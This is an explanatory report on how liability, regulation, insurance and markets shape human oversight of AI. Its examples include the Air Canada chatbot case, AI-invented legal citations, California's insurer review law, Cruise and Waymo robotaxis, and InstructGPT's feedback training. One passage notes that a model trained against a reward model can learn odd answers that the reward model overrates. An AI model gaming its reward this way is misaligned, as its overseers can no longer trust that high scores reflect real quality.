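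In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the answer had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and with interest and fees the airline owed $812.02.

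In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) calls the ruling that the airline was liable for its chatbot's mistake an incremental development, since courts had already held people liable for simpler automated tools. The opposite ruling would have been radical, because airlines pay for their employees' mistakes. If they did not have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes, replacing employees with chatbots would save them damages as well as wages. An essay quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) makes the same point about writers, lawyers and doctors, and calls excusing companies from this liability "a massive handout to companies".

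But an $812 bill like Moffatt's justifies little spending on human review. Suppose a person could check each answer before the customer saw it, at a cost of $2, and caught every error. The check would save money only if more than one answer in about 400 would otherwise lead to such a bill. Most people with a $650 grievance will not pursue it for fifteen months, as Moffatt did. If one misled customer in 50 does, the chatbot would have to mislead about one customer in eight before review saved money.

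Correcting a chatbot's wrong answer is far cheaper than having a person approve every answer, because one correction protects everyone who later asks the same question. Air Canada's employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Claims of this size therefore give a company good reason to make its chatbot controllable, by testing it against company policies and acting on complaints, but hardly any reason to have a person approve each answer. The risk of serious injury, such as from a driverless car, would justify a much more expensive check.

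### Lawyers who cited cases that don't exist

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check, because whoever signs a court filing is personally responsible for it. AI models sometimes invent court decisions that sound real, and since 2023 judges have been punishing lawyers who cite them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

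The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Most of these are not punishments of lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 1,492 American entries listed in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. In another, overlapping count, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.

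A lawyer can look up every case in a short brief in an hour or two, so even a modest chance of a $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile. Other penalties may be more serious than the fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Specialist tools do not remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found legal research products hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%.

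Despite all this, the American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers were using AI much more, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no mistakes, so sanctions may have prevented an even larger rise. The worldwide count has begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, AI errors became rarer (*p* fell), and there is little sign that lawyers got better at catching them.

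Firm size may matter. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Large firms have more people who can check a brief and a more valuable reputation to protect. But many American lawyers work alone or in small firms, which may explain part of the gap.

A second reader does not guarantee that AI errors will be caught. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case involving AI use. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge, who was supposed to act as a check on the prosecutor, as having used AI.

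Courts also care about what lawyers do once someone finds a mistake. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly as well as prevent them.

### Laws that require a person

Under liability rules, a company can decide whether a human reviewer is worth the money, but some laws require one. American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment that they consider medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has prohibited software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed doctor or another health professional competent in the clinical issues can do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.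 When the insurer writes to the treating doctor, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

The ban still lets software approve treatment by itself. This makes sense, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, so the insurer already has reason to catch it. A mistaken refusal mostly hurts the patient, so California requires a person to be involved. The law also sets deadlines, normally five business days and 72 hours for urgent cases, so that an insurer can't refuse treatment by delaying the review, but it sets no minimum time for a reviewer to spend on a case.

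The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and override or stop it. Overseers should also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two people normally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, a requirement similar to the two-officer rule in a Minuteman launch centre.

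None of these duties has started. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU had planned to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and legislators postponed the rules in May 2026. By October, the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards. Companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe know which rules are coming, but they are not yet legally required to follow Article 14.

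On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told American prosecutors to examine who was responsible for overseeing a company's AI, and whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Blanche wrote that this creates no new legal duties, but prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat it. Telling the software to "follow the law" is not enough by itself, but a company that can show who watched the AI, and what those people did, may be treated more leniently.

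### What insurers will and won't cover

Most companies pass some of their legal risk to insurers, which can weaken their incentive to check. If an insurer pays 90% of every claim and charges the same premium whatever the company does, *s* falls to 0.1 and a reviewer looks like a waste of money. Insurance can also strengthen the incentive. An insurer sees claims from many companies and may know better than any of them which checks work. In the early 2020s many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password, and a lot of companies changed their systems as a result.

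Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those covering professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

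Insurers expect companies to make mistakes, but they depend on those mistakes happening at different times. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 customers, each of which has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million AI claim. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and can set premiums to cover it. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault causes every claim, the average annual cost is the same, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. A bad software update creates the same problem for a drone fleet. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

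Verisk's new exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what exclusions of this kind cover. If an employee drafts a safety notice with a chatbot and then adds a mistake herself, it is unclear whether the resulting injury arose out of AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Many other policies do not mention AI at all, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report predicting that this omission will lead to disputed claims.

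In principle, an exclusion should make a company more careful because the company now bears the whole loss, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that many businesses have lost their cover without realising (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim, but the worry is reasonable, because a company that hasn't read its renewal papers will go on behaving as if it were insured until its first claim.

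A few insurers do price the risk of AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected and causes a loss. Armilla told the Financial Times that the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had been found to perform below expectations. To sell such a policy, an insurer must first establish how often the system goes wrong, which also helps the customer, since few companies know *p* for their own systems.

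### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under its strict liability rule, someone injured by a product must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one includes software and AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects they introduce through later updates.

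The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim's case is probably right but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Countries can no longer cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products. But the directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, so Moffatt's purely financial loss would not have qualified.

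Strict liability also makes a bad reviewer worth less to a company. In the earlier table, a reviewer who caught one error in ten saved the company $10 out of an expected loss of $100, which did not justify the $20 cost. If the company were liable only for negligence, and courts in half of the remaining cases found that it had taken reasonable care simply because it had a reviewer, the reviewer would save another $45. The total saving of $55 would then justify the cost, even though the reviewer missed 90% of the errors. Under strict liability the company would not save the $45, because care is no defence, so it has a reason to pay only for checks that prevent harm.

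Strict liability therefore seems the better rule for anyone who wants human review to be more than a formality. But the directive mainly applies to the makers of AI, and the reviewer usually works for the maker's customer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will generally still face negligence claims, and will still find it useful to show that a doctor signed the form.

### Does the reviewer catch anything?

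*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, is a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together. It statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but anyone who assumes that two checks are better than one would expect a gain.

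The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird photographs correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

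Combinations tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision, which is mostly what reviewers in business do. They did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results involved creative tasks, so that finding is less certain.

These experiments mostly measured average accuracy, which is an imperfect guide to a reviewer's value because a company may accept slightly worse average decisions if the reviewer prevents a rare disaster. The experiments also used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, which makes the findings more worrying for human review.

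A better AI can also make the person reviewing its advice less accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They had apparently assumed, with some reason, that the better AI needed little help from them.

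A notorious case of quick review comes from health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna objected that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. But patients could still be billed for that treatment, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to read a medical file.

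California's law requires a clinician who decides whether care is medically necessary to consider the patient's history. To enforce this, though, a regulator has to find out how long the clinician spent on the decision. Otherwise, an insurer could appear to comply by having a doctor deny claims without considering that history.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that this problem is general. Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he thinks, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the human overseer. He would require an agency to show first that using an algorithm is appropriate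 at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review its case before going ahead.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the right party. It is also slow, which is a bigger problem for companies than for the governments he wrote it for, because companies can lose customers to faster competitors. A company could do something similar more cheaply by adding known errors to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already test their security staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An insurer or a court could ask for the results, and a company that had never run such a test would find it harder to claim that its reviewer was a safeguard.

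### Someone to blame

A reviewer who catches no errors may still protect the company and its automated system by taking the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position, who has little control over the system, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The reviewer had the authority to stop the error, so it looks like the reviewer's fault, even if nobody could have done the job properly in the time available.

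Under ordinary rules an employer pays for its employees' negligence, so blaming one of them does not usually spare it the damages. But it can protect the company's reputation and let it keep a profitable procedure unchanged. The name and telephone number in a Californian insurer's refusal letter could help a patient's doctor reach someone who understands the decision, but they could also lead an angry doctor to blame that person instead of the insurer.

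Court sanctions can place responsibility on a person rather than a firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer revised a brief with AI and did not check the citations. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had given training to over 200 people. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

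He had the authority, time and information to check, and he got a second chance, so it is hard to call him a scapegoat. But other firms will notice that a policy and a training course can help protect the firm from a sanction, whether or not they prevent mistakes.

Another Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented citations but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. The judge in effect recognised that the lawyer hadn't had time to review it. If courts treated company reviewers the same way, and asked who had set the time limit, a nominal reviewer would give much less protection to the people in charge.

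### Losses larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safety check costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It saves the public $50 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million, so the check saves it only $2.5 million on average. Only a company worth more than $1 billion would buy it.

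A rich company that pays for human review has higher costs than a poor one that does not. If liability is the only safeguard, competition could therefore shift the most dangerous work to the companies with the fewest assets to lose. A rich company might also put the work in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. American nuclear power companies have to insure each site for about $500 million and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. They have a strong interest in each other's safety because they all pay for an accident at any one plant. The law also caps their liability at about the size of this fund, so the public would bear most of the cost of the worst accident. Compulsory insurance for AI would need insurers willing to sell it, and many are becoming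 less willing.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. The proposal depends on a small accident happening before a large one, and on a court being able to estimate how close the small one came to catastrophe.

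### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Liability gives a company a reason to employ a human reviewer only as long as the reviewer reduces its losses. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 diagnoses. A doctor who reviews them corrects 40 of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,900 correct diagnoses, which adds 99 mistakes and raises the total to 159. A patient harmed by one of those 99 could sue, and the hospital's records would contain the AI's correct diagnosis.

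Courts have penalised companies for not using safer technology. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be behind on safety. A court could similarly hold a hospital liable for letting doctors overrule a system that was clearly better than they were.

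In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predict that malpractice law will push hospitals first to use AI that diagnoses better than doctors, and eventually to rely on it alone. Few doctors would then have the practice needed to notice its mistakes. They would change the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved in diagnosis. At least for a while, such a law would leave some patients with a worse diagnosis than the AI would have given them.

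The case for keeping human review despite its cost is that every copy of an AI system shares the same faults. A hospital chain that removes its doctors from diagnosis makes fewer of the ordinary errors whose damages it pays in full. But it also takes on a small risk of misdiagnosing thousands of patients in the same way, which would leave it owing more in damages than it could ever pay.

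## Robotaxis and their regulators

In California a company needs permits to run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, and officials can suspend those permits long before an injured person could win a lawsuit. Two companies have run robotaxis in San Francisco under the same regulators. Cruise, which belonged mainly to General Motors, lost its driverless permits in 2023 and never restarted its robotaxi business. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week but lost its access to California's freeways in November 2026.

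California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars can drive themselves on public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry paying passengers.

### How Cruise lost its permits

GM bought Cruise in 2016, and in 2021 it told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. In June 2022 the utilities commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco at night. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV had Cruise halve its San Francisco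 fleet while it investigated, but Cruise kept expanding in other states.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. The rule was reasonable, because pulling over after a minor side impact clears the road, but the software applied it to the wrong kind of crash.

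Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to show them a 45-second video of the whole event, but technical problems spoiled some of the showings. Even when the video played in full, the staff never mentioned the dragging, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Two people who knew the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise gave journalists an incomplete version. The DMV maintained that it had also seen only part of the accident, according to a summary of the case by the software engineer Dan Luu.

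On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver inside. Cruise soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November, and in December it announced 900 job cuts, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

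Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators at the October meetings. But the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the firm blamed the suspension on a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff. Writing for Stanford CIS, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that GM was also a client of the firm and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise. The report is therefore poor evidence on whether GM's hopes for growth contributed to the trouble. Ten months after the report, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

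Cruise paid $500,000 in that settlement, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and $112,500 to the utilities commission. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money still needed, so the crash doesn't explain the whole loss. But if the crash accounted for even 1% of the $10 billion, that would be nearly fifty times the fines.

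### Waymo's growth and safety record

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It now gives twice as many and runs in 15 metropolitan areas. In March 2024, five months after the Cruise crash, the utilities commission let Waymo extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco.

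The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls Waymo the largest company offering robotaxis. Its exact market share is hard to establish, partly because competitors don't have to publish how far their cars drive.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported this 82% reduction in November. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

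The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently checked an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. In San Francisco, the reduction in all crashes was only 35%. Robotaxis often drive empty, so they have fewer people on board to injure, which makes the injury figures look somewhat better.

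Waymo compares its cars with people driving on ordinary streets, and the institute's study covers a period before Waymo ran driverless cars on freeways. So neither comparison shows how safe its cars are on freeways, which California has now closed to them.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, usually through a software update in the case of robotaxis. Freeway rides returned in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

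The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, and three more followed on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

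On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the DMV does not control. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand at intersections, and Waymo finished that update on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. In the meantime it had switched off the cars' ability to take passengers on freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

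The switch-off illustrates the commercial value of controllability, because Waymo could remove one ability from its entire fleet and keep the rest of its business running. But controllability also includes correcting faults, and Waymo has been worse at that. The May corrections did not keep its cars out of closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, since most of the violations came after the update.

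### What regulators can see

Regulators could act quickly against both companies because a robotaxi's worst mistakes happen in public. California has required companies to report crashes during testing since 2014, and NHTSA introduced a similar rule in 2021. A car that enters a closed lane does so in front of construction workers, and another motorist filmed the one that tried to pass the highway patrol. Everyone can tell whose car it is. The DMV can also suspend a permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk, without waiting for a court to assign blame. (Officials who have to judge an AI model before its release have much less to go on.)

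Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes, so probably nobody had grounds to sue, and liability law would have cost it little or nothing. With permits, a regulator can punish near misses too, and the penalty can be large. If each ride brings in $20, half a million rides a week bring in $10 million, and a full suspension would cost Waymo more revenue in two days than Cruise paid in fines.

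Regulators still have incomplete data on robotaxi safety. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so officials often cannot tell whether a company with more crashes has less safe cars or just more cars on the road. The institute's researchers found 89 Waymo crashes and 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. They had no mileage for Cruise, so they could not compare the two companies' crash rates.

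This creates a risk that regulators will react more to strange mistakes than to common ones. A robotaxi that drives past traffic cones will attract more attention than a hundred ordinary collisions between human drivers. If Waymo's cars turn out to be as safe on freeways as they are on streets, the ban will have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars. But construction crews depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, and the DMV had already given Waymo one chance to fix the problem.

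### Why Waymo is ahead

Waymo was more careful and more honest, but it also had other advantages, so its success is weaker evidence for the counterclaim. Alphabet is very rich and has kept funding Waymo through years of losses. Money can't be the whole explanation, because GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before losing patience, and the suspension gave GM a strong reason to reconsider.

Sensors explain even less of the difference between Waymo and Cruise. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a car needs several types of sensor, not just cameras. That may help Waymo against Tesla, which relies on cameras, but Cruise's cars also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

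Waymo's earlier start is a better explanation. It had four more years than Cruise to find unusual situations before they hurt anyone. Yet Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did, so it had not fallen far behind on permits. Cruise was also unlucky, since a human driver caused the original collision. Nobody knows what a Waymo car would have done in the same situation.

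Candour probably mattered too. The DMV left Cruise's permits in place for three weeks after the crash, and when it suspended them, it listed misrepresentation as a separate ground. It has not publicly accused Waymo of hiding the freeway incidents, and it restricted only Waymo's freeway driving. But Cruise's car severely injured someone, so Cruise might have received the harsher penalty even if its staff had described the dragging at every meeting. Waymo also voluntarily publishes its mileage, which lets outsiders check its safety claims. A company with a good record has an obvious reason to do this, so Waymo's openness is partly a result of its record.

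Regulators let Cruise and Waymo remove the human driver from the car, and they responded to trouble by requiring one again. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A company can therefore earn permission to stop paying for a driver. For Cruise and Waymo, competition and regulation rewarded cars that behaved predictably and a company that could correct them, but not human approval of each action.

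### What remote staff can do

Waymo's robotaxis still get some help from remote workers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service has "a lot of human components behind the scenes". When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a remote worker a question and live camera images. The worker can, for example, confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The software normally still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion.

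This arrangement works best when the car has already stopped and has detected that it needs help. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error won't trigger a request for help. Remote workers are also too slow to prevent most crashes. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet a second, so if a worker needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car will have travelled about 950 feet. Remote staff provide full human oversight only in some slow or stationary situations.

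Cruise's cars seem to have needed a lot of help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff had to assist a car every two and a half to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. This help did not protect the woman in the San Francisco crash. Fortune (2024) later reconstructed the crash and reported that even an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen that evening.

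Remote help can also run short just when a whole fleet needs it. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Waymo could hire enough staff for such a day, but most of them would have little to do on other days. The company chose instead to update the software so that the cars could handle dark lights more decisively.

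## What customers reward in AI assistants

In most places a company can sell an AI assistant without a permit, so customers have more influence over the product than passengers have over a robotaxi. Early on, they wanted a model that did what they asked. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word in text from the internet, and often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments.

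### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions better. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person will like an answer. Finally, the main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read the answers in this last step, so a limited amount of human judgement could guide a great deal of training.

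The difference between two of the reward model's scores is a forecast of which answer a person will choose:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. In the last step, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score when the main model drifted far from the way it had written after imitating the contractors. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and without a penalty the main model can learn strange answers that the reward model overrates.

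The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.) When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received examples to help it follow the instruction. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

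The training also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on one test but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests. A stronger drift penalty would have been simpler, but it did not fully restore the reading scores and made the answers less popular.

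The last step of training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A developer could therefore please its customers more, for far less money, by collecting human feedback than by building a model 100 times as large. Ouyang and colleagues also recognized that customers might have chosen the unaligned model if alignment had made it much less capable. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT in November 2022, and its competitors soon did the same.

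However, people's preference was mostly for steerability, which also lets users steer a model towards harm. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be respectful, but much more when they told it to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was probably that it usually followed instructions even if the result could hurt someone.

### What business buyers pay for

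Developers now often train on millions of examples, some of them machine-written, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Every serious competitor sells a model that follows instructions, so buyers have to choose on other grounds.

Investors in AI companies paid for some of the best-known surveys of business customers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology executives in 2025 and found that security and cost were becoming more important to buyers relative to accuracy and reliability. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, found the same year that companies cared more about a model's performance than its price. The two firms also disagreed about which company led the market, with Andreessen Horowitz naming OpenAI and Menlo naming Anthropic.

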